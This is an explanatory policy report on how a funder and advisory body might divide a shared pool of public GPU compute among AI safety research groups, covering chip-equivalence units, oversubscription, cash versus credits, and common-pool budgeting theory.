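# How to divide a shared pool of public computing among AI safety research groups

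## What is being divided, and who takes part?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work consists of experiments in which researchers run AI models, look inside them or retrain them. These experiments require processing capacity, known as compute. Most compute comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at the same time. The large AI companies have many GPUs, while university groups and nonprofits tend to have few.

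A government, or several donors together, can narrow that difference by paying for a pool, a fixed quantity of compute that many groups share over a period such as a year. If the groups need more than the pool holds, somebody has to work out who gets how much. An advisory body can do this job. It is a committee that recommends a division to whoever pays for the machines or runs them.

### Compute and its units

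The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU reserved for one hour. Harvard University's Kempner Institute, which runs a large academic cluster, offers award winners up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Awards request for proposals*. That is at most 46,080 GPU-hours (64 × 30 × 24). Eight GPUs running for 240 days come to the same total, but the two aren't interchangeable, because a model may be too big for the memory of eight GPUs, and few researchers can wait eight months for a result.

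A cluster is a set of GPUs on a fast shared network, so that many of them can work on one job. Its size limits how much computing there is to divide. Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine in the UK's public AI Research Resource (AIRR), has 5,448 GPUs according to the government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. It can deliver at most about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, and repairs and idle time reduce the actual total. The AIRR machine at Cambridge uses chips from a different maker, so a GPU-hour there is not equivalent to one in Bristol.

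Compute also comes as cloud credits, which a group spends on machines that a commercial provider runs. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, a Romanian news report that relays Politico, compares credits to a prepaid voucher that the holder can spend only on compute and can't exchange for cash. A pool of credits is measured in money, so the number of GPU-hours it buys depends on the provider's price. If a hypothetical price of \$2 per GPU-hour rose to \$4, \$50,000 would buy 12,500 hours instead of 25,000.

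### What safety groups do with it

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. A group might feed several thousand true and false statements to an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), record the activity of its internal units, and test whether a simple classifier can separate true from false using the recordings alone. The group needs GPUs mostly to hold the model in memory, and the total GPU-hours can be modest.

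Evaluation means testing what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose a group gives a model 500 computer tasks to see how often it steps outside its instructions, and repeats each task ten times because the behaviour varies. If each of the 5,000 attempts takes half an hour and the model occupies eight GPUs, running them one after another uses 20,000 GPU-hours. If the same eight GPUs can handle 20 attempts at once, the total drops to 1,000. In this made-up example, software choices alone change the compute needed by a factor of twenty, which is a good reason not to accept a request for compute without checking it.

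A training experiment could address one of the topics suggested in Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), in which the AI company offers up to \$50,000 in credits per grant. The question is whether researchers can fine-tune a model (train it further) so that its defensive cyber skills improve a lot and its offensive ones hardly at all. One way to find out would be to train several copies on different mixtures of data, with a separate training run for each mixture, and test every copy on both kinds of skill.

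### Four parties and one award

The funder pays for the pool and sets its size. The operator, a computing centre or cloud provider, runs the machines. The advisory body recommends how to divide the pool, and the research groups apply and do the research. An organisation may hold more than one of these roles, or share one. The OECD's policy database entry *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) describes the UK pool as a partnership between the government, the national research funder UKRI, and several universities and technology partners. The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* describes a \$3 million pool of credits for up to 200 scientists, in which Google supplies the technology and the European Commission alone picks the recipients.

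Committees also differ in how much power they hold. Under the Kempner Institute's (2024) cluster rules, a faculty member can sponsor an outside collaborator, but only the cluster committee can grant access, case by case. In the rest of this report, "advisory body" means a group that only makes recommendations, while the funder or operator keeps the formal decision.

The path of an award is easiest to see in an actual call. On 21 November 2025 the UK government published *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), with 200,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours on offer to researchers using AI in fields such as nuclear fusion and materials science. Applicants had until 21 December. They filled in an online form, which the assessors did not score, and attached a longer application. Independent panellists then assessed the proposals on four things:

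- fit with the priority areas and credible research outcomes;
- ambition, or an opportunity that would not exist without the machines;
- previous use of GPUs, with evidence that progress now depended on having more;
- ethics and responsible research.

The panel included AI and scientific researchers as well as experts in high-performance computing, so it had the expertise for two separate checks. In a scientific review, researchers judge a proposal's merit. In a technical review, computing staff check that a request is feasible and correctly sized. A group's claim is the amount of computing it can show it needs after such checks, and its award is the amount it finally gets. When the claims add up to more than the pool, the pool is oversubscribed, and at least some groups must get awards smaller than their claims.

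Most large centres follow a similar process from here. The operator opens an account for the project and credits it with the awarded hours. A researcher submits a job, stating how many GPUs it needs and for how long. A scheduling program holds the job in a queue, starts it when enough GPUs are free, and deducts the hours from the account. The award therefore caps the hours a group can use, usually with an expiry date, and a group with plenty of hours left may still have to wait its turn. Spread evenly over six months, 200,000 GPU-hours would keep about 46 GPUs running day and night.

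### Three separate decisions

How large the pool is, who may use it, and how its hours are split among eligible groups are separate decisions, and different people often make them.

The size of the pool usually depends on a budget. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the UK government put £250 million into the first stage of AIRR, then pledged more than £1 billion towards making it twenty times larger by 2030. The panellists who read applications can only allocate the computing that this money has bought.

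Who can apply may change from call to call, even for the same machines. Charities and companies could apply to the AI for Science call described above. For the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, the government accepted only groups from universities and public sector research organisations, which excluded independent nonprofits. Admission can also depend on how much compute a group requests. When the UK was planning its public pool, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues proposed a tiered system in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, in which users of more compute would have to do more to demonstrate responsible use or accept outside scrutiny.

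The committee admits groups before it divides the pool, and the number it admits determines the average share. With 1,000,000 GPU-hours, ten groups would average 100,000 each and twenty would average 50,000 under any formula.

A recent donation shows that the size of a pool, who can use it and how it is split can be decided separately. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged compute worth \$250 million over five years, or \$50 million a year, for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The pledge sets the size of the pool but only partly settles who can use it. NVIDIA named three research centres that will get a proportion of the compute, while the majority goes to the wider UK field. It announced nothing more exact about the split. A week later, Carrillo (2026) reported in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI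 safety research in UK* that Imperial College London, one of the three centres, had given no details of which projects or departments would benefit.

The funder also matters. In a public pool the government pays, and public rules apply. AIRR awards, for instance, must comply with UK subsidy law, and projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. In a consortium pool several organisations pay jointly and agree the terms among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* is funded this way, by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors, though it awards grants rather than computing time. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, combines public and consortium funding. Its backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A consortium can bring in money that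 a science ministry doesn't have. But some of the paying members make the models that safety groups want to examine, so a committee dividing such a pool needs more independence from its funders than a committee dividing telescope time.

### How large is the compute gap?

Complaints about the gap in compute between academia and industry are older than the current pools. In evidence submitted to the UK's *Future of compute review*, a group of AI governance experts described the gap as large and asked the government to expand academic compute, especially for work on beneficial applications, safety and security.

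In the most recent overview, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026), the American computing professors Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such models, identified none from academia. They also cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. For comparison, the UK's entry-level award of up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months is enough to run just under five GPUs continuously.

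These figures are from 2024, though Allen and Taufer wrote in November 2026, and the gap has probably widened since. They also report that training compute for notable models doubles roughly every five months, which would mean about a 28-fold increase over two years. A direct comparison of how many chips companies and universities or nonprofits had in 2025 or 2026 would be better evidence, but none has been found.

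*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, but a few very large projects raised the mean to 46. Hao and colleagues found no strong overall difference in GPU counts between academic and industrial papers. Only papers on pre-training, the initial training of a model on very large datasets, used significantly more GPUs. Industry did dominate the top end when they measured processing speed instead of the number of GPUs.

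That doesn't refute the gap, because a company's main training runs mostly never become conference papers, so a sample of papers misses the work where the gap is largest. The counts are also shaky. Only about 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used, and where Hao and colleagues could check a paper against its author's own account, 46% of authors reported more GPUs than their papers stated and 15% reported fewer. The finding does suggest that a lot of publishable work fits on a handful of GPUs, and that a pool matters most to groups whose experiments need more.

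It is also unclear how much more a group achieves with more compute. In the same data, citations rose only modestly with the number of GPUs and somewhat more clearly with total processing speed, and the reputations and networks of well-equipped institutions could explain part of both increases. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which covers papers at leading language-processing conferences, has the opposite emphasis in its title. Citations are also a poor measure of safety value. A funder can justify a pool because some experiments can't happen without it, but should be more cautious about assuming that doubling a group's computing hours doubles its findings.

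Opening a shared pool doesn't close the gap by itself, either. Allen and Taufer note that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive tier in the US, accounted for about 71% of users and roughly three-quarters of computing time on national academic computing resources. According to Antena 3, smaller labs also struggle to buy capacity commercially, and the big providers often prefer long contracts with the largest AI labs.

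None of these numbers separates safety researchers from everyone else in AI. The closest thing to direct testimony comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which says on its *Compute Cluster* page that many researchers outside industry can't pursue advanced safety work because large models cost too much to run. The Center runs a free cluster of 80 GPUs for such work, so it knows its applicants, but it also has an interest in showing that the cluster is needed.

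### Does a pool like this exist yet?

We know of no public computing pool that is both reserved for AI safety groups and divided by an advisory body, though one may exist. Several schemes come close.

NVIDIA's pledge is only for safety and security research, but it is one company's donation, and NVIDIA named no body to divide it. The government-led Alignment Project has an expert advisory board. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and it can supplement cash grants with credits for cloud computing and for querying companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute presents this compute as part of a support package and has published no rule for dividing it. The institute has closed applications and thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, runs *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which covers science as well as safety. The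 programme offers compute, grants and office space in San Francisco and Berlin, and gives priority to projects that will work there in person.

The UK's public pool has the machines and the independent panels, but neither of the two calls above lists AI safety as a priority area. A government could create a set-aside, which would reserve part of the pool for AI safety.

Evidence on how to divide a safety pool has to come from the Center for AI Safety's cluster and from analogous pools, mainly the national computing centres that have divided computing time among scientists for years. Applying lessons from those analogous pools to safety research is an inference, and it could be wrong. Safety research is a small field, so reviewers with no tie to any applicant may be hard to find. Its experiments also depend on which models companies have just released, so a group may have trouble predicting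 in January what it will need in September.

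## How does compute differ from grant money?

A funder with \$10 million for safety research could award it as grants, or buy computing time and award hours. Research councils have divided money among scientists for generations, and having the same committees divide hours the same way would be easy and would work for part of the job. But hours differ from money in ways that change what a good division looks like.

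### Unused hours can't be saved

A research group can usually spend leftover grant money later, but it can't save unused computing time. If 1,000 GPUs stand idle for a week, the pool loses 168,000 GPU-hours. The H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, rented for \$2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to the transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the lost hours are worth about \$460,000.

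The rules for Canada's national research machines follow from this. *Allocations and compute scheduling*, from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, defines an award as an average rate of use over a period, usually a year. If a cluster is down for a week of maintenance, its groups get no extra week, because there is no spare machine time to give them. A group that puts off its work until late in the year will probably miss its target. Suppose ten groups each get a tenth of a 1,000-GPU pool for a year and all of them wait until the last month. They would need 12,000 GPUs that month to use their full awards.

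An allocator has to ask when a group will use its hours as well as how many it needs, and has to plan for spare hours. In 2025 Canadian researchers asked for more than twice the available GPU capacity, yet the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) awarded only 70% of that capacity through its annual competition. The rest did not have to sit idle, because any researcher with an account can run low-priority jobs on unused machines. Empire AI's *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta* describes a similar arrangement at a New York consortium, where projects that have used up their allocation can still run jobs in free queues, though the system may interrupt them. No grant-maker would let a group keep spending after its grant ran out, but an extra hour on an otherwise idle GPU costs little more than the electricity.

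Some operators also discourage groups from booking time they won't use. Singapore's national supercomputing centre (NSCC) bills a project for the hours it forecast or the hours it used, whichever is higher (*Strategic Resource Allocation Policy, Pricing & FAQ*, 2026). Others, such as the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, take hours back during the year (*Allocation Reduction Information*).

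### Some awards are too small to be worth anything

A group whose travel budget is halved can still go to half as many conferences, but some experiments can't run at all on half the GPUs they need. For example, if a model has 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the parameters alone take up 140 GB of memory. The common version of the H100 has 80 GB, so a group with only one can't load the model. It could compress the parameters, but then it would be studying a slightly different model.

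Some experiments also need a minimum total number of GPU-hours. If a single training run needs 60,000 GPU-hours, a group with 30,000 ends up with a half-trained model. If the plan was twelve runs of 5,000 GPU-hours each, 30,000 is enough for six, which may still answer part of the question. The minimum useful scale of an experiment is the smallest award, in GPUs at one time and in total hours, that gives a usable result.

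Grant money has thresholds as well, since a group can't rent a third of a machine. However, a group can usually combine two small grants into a large one, but it can't combine four GPUs in Bristol with four in Cambridge into one eight-GPU machine.

A committee should therefore ask each applicant how much compute it wants and the smallest amount it would accept rather than have nothing. These minimums complicate any formula that cuts all awards in proportion, and applicants will be tempted to exaggerate them if a high minimum protects them from cuts. Computing staff can fairly easily check how much memory an experiment needs, but how many repetitions it needs is more a matter of scientific judgement.

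Minimums in published rules often have a purpose other than ensuring that each project gets enough compute to be useful. Canada's competition accepts GPU requests only above a floor of about two H100s for a year, which the Digital Research Alliance of Canada set partly to limit the number of applications for peer review. NSCC Singapore comes closer to ensuring useful allocations. It expects jobs to make routine, efficient use of at least four GPUs and gives approved projects 100% of what they asked for, so no approved project gets too little to be useful, though many applicants get nothing.

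A small experiment can leave much of a GPU idle, but splitting GPUs has mostly solved this problem. Canadian centres can divide an H100 into as many as seven slices, each with its own memory, and one slice is enough for a student testing a small classifier.

### An hour on one chip is not an hour on another

A dollar buys the same amount whichever grant it comes from, but how much computing a GPU-hour provides depends on the chip, its memory and the network between machines. Until 2023 the Canadian system counted all GPUs as equal, which caused problems in dividing the machines and running jobs on them. In 2024 the Digital Research Alliance of Canada replaced the GPU-year with the Reference GPU Unit, or RGU.

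An RGU score combines three measurements of a chip. Two are speeds, for calculations with 32-bit numbers (FP32) and with coarser 16-bit numbers (FP16), which are accurate enough for most AI work and faster to process. The third is memory. The Alliance chose weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, on the grounds that about half its users mainly need FP32, the other half mainly need FP16, and many in both camps run out of memory. The reference chip is NVIDIA's A100 with 40 GB, which scores 1.0 on each measurement and, for historical reasons, counts as 4.0 units. For any other chip:

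RGU = 4.0 × (0.4 × FP32 score + 0.4 × FP16 score + 0.2 × memory score)

An H100 with 80 GB scores 3.44, 3.17 and 2.0, which comes to 12.2 units.

A group that asks for 13 A100s for a year is requesting 13 × 4.0 = 52 RGU-years. If the committee approves the full request but has to move the project to a cluster of H100s, the group still gets 52 RGU-years, which is 52 ÷ 12.2, or about 4.3 H100s for the year. In 2025, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada put the cost of buying and running the machines at \$1,167.07 Canadian per RGU-year, so the award is worth \$60,688. At the same rate, an hour costs about \$0.53 on an A100 and \$1.63 on an H100.

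The unit is an average, and few groups are average users, so two groups can get very different amounts of work done with the same number of units. In the Alliance's own comparison, an A100 uses four times as many units as an older chip, the P100, which is rated at 1.0 unit. On FP32 work the A100 is only about twice as fast, so a group gets more done per unit on the P100. On FP16 work the A100 is about 30 times as fast, so a group gets roughly 7.5 times as much done per unit as it would on the P100. Most safety groups would be doing FP16 work.

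The advice can reverse when a group mainly needs memory. An interpretability group that wants to keep a 140 GB model loaded could use four 40 GB A100s, for 16 units, or two H100s, for 24.4. If the group spends most of the day looking at recordings while the model sits idle, the extra 8.4 units for faster chips are a waste of its award.

A safety pool could set its own weights. A hypothetical mix of 70% FP16, 30% memory and no FP32 would lower the H100 from 12.2 to 11.3 units and the 12 GB P100 from 1.0 to about 0.4. The exact weights matter little unless the pool includes old chips.

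Other countries use quite different exchange rates. NeSI's *What Is an Allocation?* lists the charges on New Zealand's national platform, and Singapore sets prices in money.

| Country | A100 | H100 | A100-hours per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 4.0 units | 12.2 units | 3.05 |
| New Zealand | 36 units per hour | 162 units per hour | 4.5 |
| Singapore | S\$0.44 per hour | S\$0.98 per hour | 2.2 |

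A group that moved an award of 10,000 H100-hours to A100s would get about 22,000 hours at Singapore's rate and 45,000 at New Zealand's. The rates may differ partly because the centres are trying to measure different things, since a price set to recover costs needn't reflect a chip's speed. A new pool has no neutral rate to copy, so it should publish the rate it picks and explain why.

None of these units accounts for network speed. Sixty-four GPUs on a slow network may be useless for a training run that needs all of them at once, yet they count the same as sixty-four on a fast one. The units also leave out the work of adapting software. Pomorski (2026), in *Running AMD GPUs and APUs on Alliance clusters*, expects Canadian users to need help when they switch from NVIDIA's chips to those of its competitor AMD, but an AMD hour counts for no less when a group loses a month to the switch.

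Unlike grant money, a shared pool of compute is often several separate pools. In 2025, requests for Narval, a Canadian cluster with A100s, came to 4.6 times its GPU capacity, while requests for Trillium, which has H100s, came to 1.3 times its capacity.

### Groups get in each other's way

Unlike spending grant money, using a shared cluster slows down other groups, because a GPU that is running one group's job can't start anyone else's. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada therefore bases a group's recorded usage on what the group keeps others from using, whether or not the group uses it.

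Suppose each RGU on a cluster comes with three processor cores. A job that asks for one RGU and five cores takes cores that belong with other GPUs, which may then sit idle. The Alliance charges the job for 5 ÷ 3 RGUs, about 1.7, instead of one. Two equal awards can therefore run out at different speeds, and a group with badly configured jobs will get less computing from its award than it expected.

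The same accounting gives a compute funder an exact record of use, which grant-makers rarely have. The scheduling program logs every job. In Canada, a group can look up its daily use, broken down by user. A grant-maker often waits a year for a financial report, while a compute allocator can notice in the second month that a group hasn't started and ask why.

But the log records reservations, so a GPU that a researcher booked and forgot about looks as busy as one training a model. And if future awards depend on past use, a group has a reason to run pointless jobs to keep its recorded use high. The log can show an allocator that something is wrong, but it is a poor measure of research.

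### Chips age, and usually lose value

People commonly assume that a GPU has a useful life of six years. If so, a new machine that sits idle for six months while a committee decides how to divide it loses a twelfth of its useful life. Grant money delayed for six months loses only a little of its value to inflation.

Chip age also matters for long awards. A hundred GPUs may seem generous in the first year but meagre by the fourth, when companies are running chips several times as fast. Safety groups want to study current models, which tend to grow, while the old chips still do the same number of calculations per hour. An allocator that promises GPU hours several years ahead should specify the chip or promise RGUs instead.

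In 2026, contrary to the usual pattern, H100 rents rose 35% between January and the autumn, and even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which relays figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the price of an H100 hour rose from \$2.69 to \$3.28 within a month. A shortage can hold up the price of old hardware for a while, but a funder shouldn't plan a five-year pool assuming the shortage will last.

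### Hours don't pay salaries

A group can't use GPU-hours to hire the engineer it needs to run its experiments. University departments with few GPUs often have few people who know how to spread a large model across many GPUs, so an award can go to a group that can't use it. If the hours have an expiry date, the group may not have time to raise the money and recruit someone before then.

As a partial remedy, NeSI allocates computing power together with a number of hours of its own scientific programmers' time, to be used between two dates. The Alignment Project offers another by combining cash grants with computing credits. An allocator without cash or staff time to give should at least ask who will do the work and who is paying them. Otherwise the pool will favour groups that already have money, even though it is meant to help groups that lack resources.

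### Would cash or credits be better?

Many of these problems would disappear if the funder gave groups money and let them rent their own GPUs. A group could pick the provider and the chip, wait to rent until its code was ready, and spend part of the money on an engineer. Groups wouldn't have to queue behind each other, and the funder wouldn't need an operator or an exchange rate between chips.

The main drawback of this freedom is the higher price. Canada's rate of \$1.63 for an H100-hour is about 40% below the market price of \$2.74, and the true gap is wider because the Canadian dollar is worth less than the American one. The comparison is rough because the Canadian rate is for 2025, the market price is for October 2026, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada warns that its rates are not market values. Still, \$2.74 is low for a small customer. The median advertised price that week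 was \$3.53, and the cloud company Nebius raised its list price from \$3.85 to \$4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). A \$50,000 grant would have bought 12,987 hours from Nebius in September and 11,111 in October.

Cash may also fail to buy what the group needs at any price. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that, as of that spring, half the providers SemiAnalysis had asked for a block of 64 H100-generation GPUs had sold out completely. Many large providers prefer contracts of a year or more, which a funder buying for fifty groups can sign but a group with \$50,000 can't. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals and sells market data, so it has some interest in making the shortage sound dramatic, but other sources report price rises that are consistent with its account.

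A funder that buys hardware takes on the price risk itself. Unnamed sources in Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي* say server makers have been asking customers for 25% to 30% more, and sometimes 45% more, than the price they agreed months earlier. The funder also risks buying when prices are at their peak. By late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, though in the same period EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 rents were still rising week to week. If prices fall, groups with cash will be better off than groups with hours from a pool that bought early.

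The use of compute is also easier to control than the use of cash. A funder can attach conditions to a cash grant, but it relies mostly on the group's own reports to learn whether the group kept them. The operator of a shared pool can see which accounts are running very large jobs and suspend them. This matters if the funder wants the tiered access that Whittlestone and colleagues proposed, with stricter checks on larger users. Cloud credits are a compromise between cash and pooled compute. The group keeps some choice over chips and timing but depends on one company's terms and prices. A funder can reduce the price risk by negotiating credits in hours on a named chip instead of in dollars.

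Singapore combines the two approaches. NSCC Singapore asks researchers to include a compute budget in their grant proposals, priced at commercial cloud rates. If the national centre turns a project down, the group can use that money to rent from a company. If the centre accepts it, the group pays the centre's lower rate. Suppose a project needs 50,000 H100-hours at an invented commercial rate of S\$3.50 per hour. The grant includes S\$175,000 for compute, and the centre charges S\$49,000. With the grant agency's permission, the group can spend the remaining S\$126,000 on more computing or on other parts of the project. The drawback is that the agency has to set aside the full commercial price for every project, including those that turn out not to need it.

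Compute hours bought in bulk seem better for large experiments, where price and guaranteed blocks of GPUs matter most. Cash or credits suit small and unpredictable work, such as a two-week test of a newly released model. This judgement is based on general computing markets, and no trial has compared the two approaches for safety groups.

### When a group needs a model more than chips

Some safety work has to be done on the most capable models, known as frontier models, but the companies that own them often don't release the parameters. Outsiders use such a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send it inputs while it stays on the company's machines. Giving a group more GPU-hours doesn't give it access to the parameters.

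In 2022, while the US was still planning its National AI Research Resource, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, argued that the resource should provide access to models as well as chips, largely because of cost. It estimated that training PaLM, then a leading Google model, cost \$9 million to \$17 million. A published study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 probably needed about 10,000 short prompts, at an estimated cost of \$24. The paper recommended letting researchers spend compute awards on API use, even when another organisation hosts the model. Whittlestone and colleagues similarly told the UK government that if the aim is to let academics scrutinise frontier models, giving them access to those models is more direct than providing a supercomputer.

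The US has partly taken up the idea. Researchers can apply for API access to certain models through the same process as for computing time, according to the National Science Foundation's brochure *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

The argument is limited because the prices are four years old, and a test in which a model works for hours on a task uses far more text than a short prompt. Interpretability researchers also need to see inside a model, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. Anderljung and colleagues thought companies could let outsiders analyse a model's inner workings remotely without handing over its parameters, but the companies would have to agree. Anderljung and colleagues also expected developers to keep more and more models behind APIs. Many developers have, but capable open-weight models have appeared as well, and SemiAnalysis lists demand for two of them,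 GLM and Kimi K2.5, among the causes of the 2026 shortage. A group that studies open-weight models does need chips.

An advisory body can divide a budget for API use much as it divides computing hours. It can't divide permission to study a restricted model this way, because the company either grants permission or doesn't. The funder has to negotiate that permission before the call for applications opens, and applicants should state on the form whether they lack API budget or permission.

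### What carries over from grant-making

Applications for compute need much the same human review as applications for grant money. Someone has to judge whether a project is worth doing, and reviewers may have friends or rivals among the applicants. At the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, more than 100 volunteer experts from Canadian academic institutions score new applications. They must accept a conflict-of-interest policy and sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see any application. The computing staff who do the technical review also sign a non-disclosure agreement. A safety pool needs both rules at least as much, since applications may describe unpublished ways to make a model misbehave.

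Compute programs can also publish their criteria and results, as grant programs do. The Alliance lists its successful projects each year and what they received. Compute awards can also go through the usual university administration. In Singapore, research offices collect the applications, accept or reject awards on the researchers' behalf, and receive the invoices.

Canada's Alliance tells applicants that the size of a request has no direct bearing on the quality of the research, and that important work can come from a small award. This would also be sound advice for a committee dividing money. Reviewers used to large grants going to distinguished groups may need repeated reminders of it.

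## Who should set the size of the pool?

The funder should set the size of the pool before anyone discusses shares, and the body that recommends the shares shouldn't vote on the total. The reasons come mostly from research on public budgets, where many claimants draw on the same money and each bears only a small part of the cost of its requests. How far those reasons apply to compute depends on who pays for it and how much the funder can find out about what the groups need.

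### Why a shared bill leads to large requests

*The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981) models how legislatures approve local projects that cost more than they are worth. A new road benefits one district, but taxpayers in every district share the bill. With n equal districts, each pays 1/n of the cost, so a district's representative wants a bigger road than the district would buy with its own money. As the number of districts grows, each one's share of the bill shrinks and the roads get bigger. Political scientists call this the "law of 1/n", an example of the wider common-pool problem.

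Let b(x) be the benefit of a project of size x and c(x) its cost, where each extra unit of size adds less benefit than the one before. The best size is where an extra unit adds as much benefit as cost, or b′(x) = c′(x). A district that pays 1/n of the cost prefers a larger project, where b′(x) = c′(x)/n. The full model, which Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2021) restate in *Supplementary Materials for “The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending”*, also counts money spent inside the district as a gain to the district, because local firms get the work. A university that hosts a consortium's cluster similarly gains the jobs that come with it.

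Suppose a GPU-hour costs \$2 and a group that already has x hours would gain 4 − x/50,000 dollars' worth of research from one more. The first hour is worth \$4, the 50,000th is worth \$3 and the 100,000th is worth \$2, so a group paying the full cost asks for 100,000 hours. If five such groups split the total bill equally, an extra hour costs the group that asks for it only \$0.40. Each group then asks for 180,000 hours, the point at which 4 − x/50,000 = 0.40.

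If all five groups do the same, they ask for 900,000 hours instead of 500,000. The total benefit of x hours to one group is 4x − x²/100,000 dollars, which comes to \$300,000 for 100,000 hours and \$396,000 for 180,000. Each group's last 80,000 hours cost \$160,000 but add only \$96,000 of benefit, so each group ends up \$36,000 ahead instead of \$100,000. But no group gains by cutting its request alone. If one group cut its request to 100,000 hours while the others kept theirs, it would lose \$96,000 of benefit and take only \$32,000 off its own bill.

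| Groups sharing the bill | Cost to a group of one more hour | Hours each group asks for | Benefit minus cost, per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$2.00 | 100,000 | \$100,000 |
| 5 | \$0.40 | 180,000 | \$36,000 |
| 10 | \$0.20 | 190,000 | \$19,000 |
| 20 | \$0.10 | 195,000 | \$9,750 |
| Groups pay nothing | \$0 | 200,000 | \$0 |

The last row is the closest to a public pool, where the funder pays for everything. Each group asks for hours until another one would be useless to it, and a funder that granted every request would spend exactly as much as the research was worth. The groups in this example are honest about having a use for all of those hours, but some of the hours are worth less than \$2 each.

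The benefit curve is invented, and a real one would have jumps because some experiments have a minimum useful scale. The evidence from actual legislatures is also much weaker than the logic suggests. *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending* (Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues, 2022) pooled 30 articles and found no robust effect of legislature size on spending in either direction. For single-chamber legislatures and upper houses, it found moderate support for the prediction that larger bodies spend more, but the studies better suited to showing cause and effect tended to find that larger legislatures spent less. Theorists had shown by 2008 that the prediction can reverse under different assumptions, such as how much taxes damage the economy.

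This doesn't make the arithmetic wrong. Party leaders, finance ministries and voters restrain legislatures, and some of these may cancel out the incentive. A compute pool sized by adding up requests would have none of these restraints, so the example probably fits it better than it fits parliaments. Still, the meta-analysis is a good reason not to claim to know how large the overspending would be.

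### Fixing the total first

Finance ministries have a standard remedy, called top-down budgeting, in which the government agrees a ceiling on total spending before negotiating what each ministry gets. According to the OECD's *Top-down expenditure ceilings*, the UK switched in 1992 to starting its budget process with a cabinet decision on the total, rather than with letters in which departments bid for money. In a 2023 survey, 33 of 36 OECD countries reported using such ceilings. The OECD advises governments not to change the ceiling while they are preparing the budget. Ljungman's *Top-Down Budgeting* (2009), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, argues that starting from the total strengthens discipline and improves the choice between priorities.

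Voting on the total first doesn't by itself guarantee a smaller budget, though. *Budget Processes* (Ehrhart, Gardner and colleagues, 2006) tested this with 128 groups of five people in a laboratory at the University of Karlsruhe. Each group voted by simple majority on how many tokens to spend on two or four activities. Half the groups voted on one activity at a time, and the other half voted on the total and then on how to divide it. The experimenters assigned each participant a target budget and paid them more the closer the result came to it.

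In one version with two activities, the five assigned budgets were (6, 13), (7, 9), (8, 16), (11, 12) and (11, 14). Under majority rule, the middle preference should win. If the group votes on each activity separately, the middle preferences are 8 and 13, which gives a budget of 21. If it votes on the total first, the preferred totals are 16, 19, 23, 24 and 25, so 23 should win and the budget is larger. In another version, the experimenters changed the fourth person's budget from (11, 12) to (9, 9). The middle preferences for the two activities are still 8 and 13, but the middle total drops to 19, so voting on the total first makes the budget smaller.

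The groups behaved much as the theory predicts. When participants knew each other's assigned budgets, voting first on the total raised its average from 21.4 to 22.5 in the first version and lowered it from 21.4 to 19.0 in the second. Ehrhart and colleagues concluded that anyone who wants discipline should pay more attention to who holds which powers than to the order of the votes.

In the experiment, the same five people set the total and divided it, so the total was just another way of adding up their own wishes. A committee of safety researchers that voted first on the size of the pool and then on the shares would be in the same position. A funder has other uses for its money and pays the full \$2 for each hour, so it has a reason to stop somewhere near 100,000 hours per group. Having different people make the two decisions therefore matters more than getting the order right, though a funder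 that waits to see the shares before it commits to a total will find it hard to keep the decisions separate.

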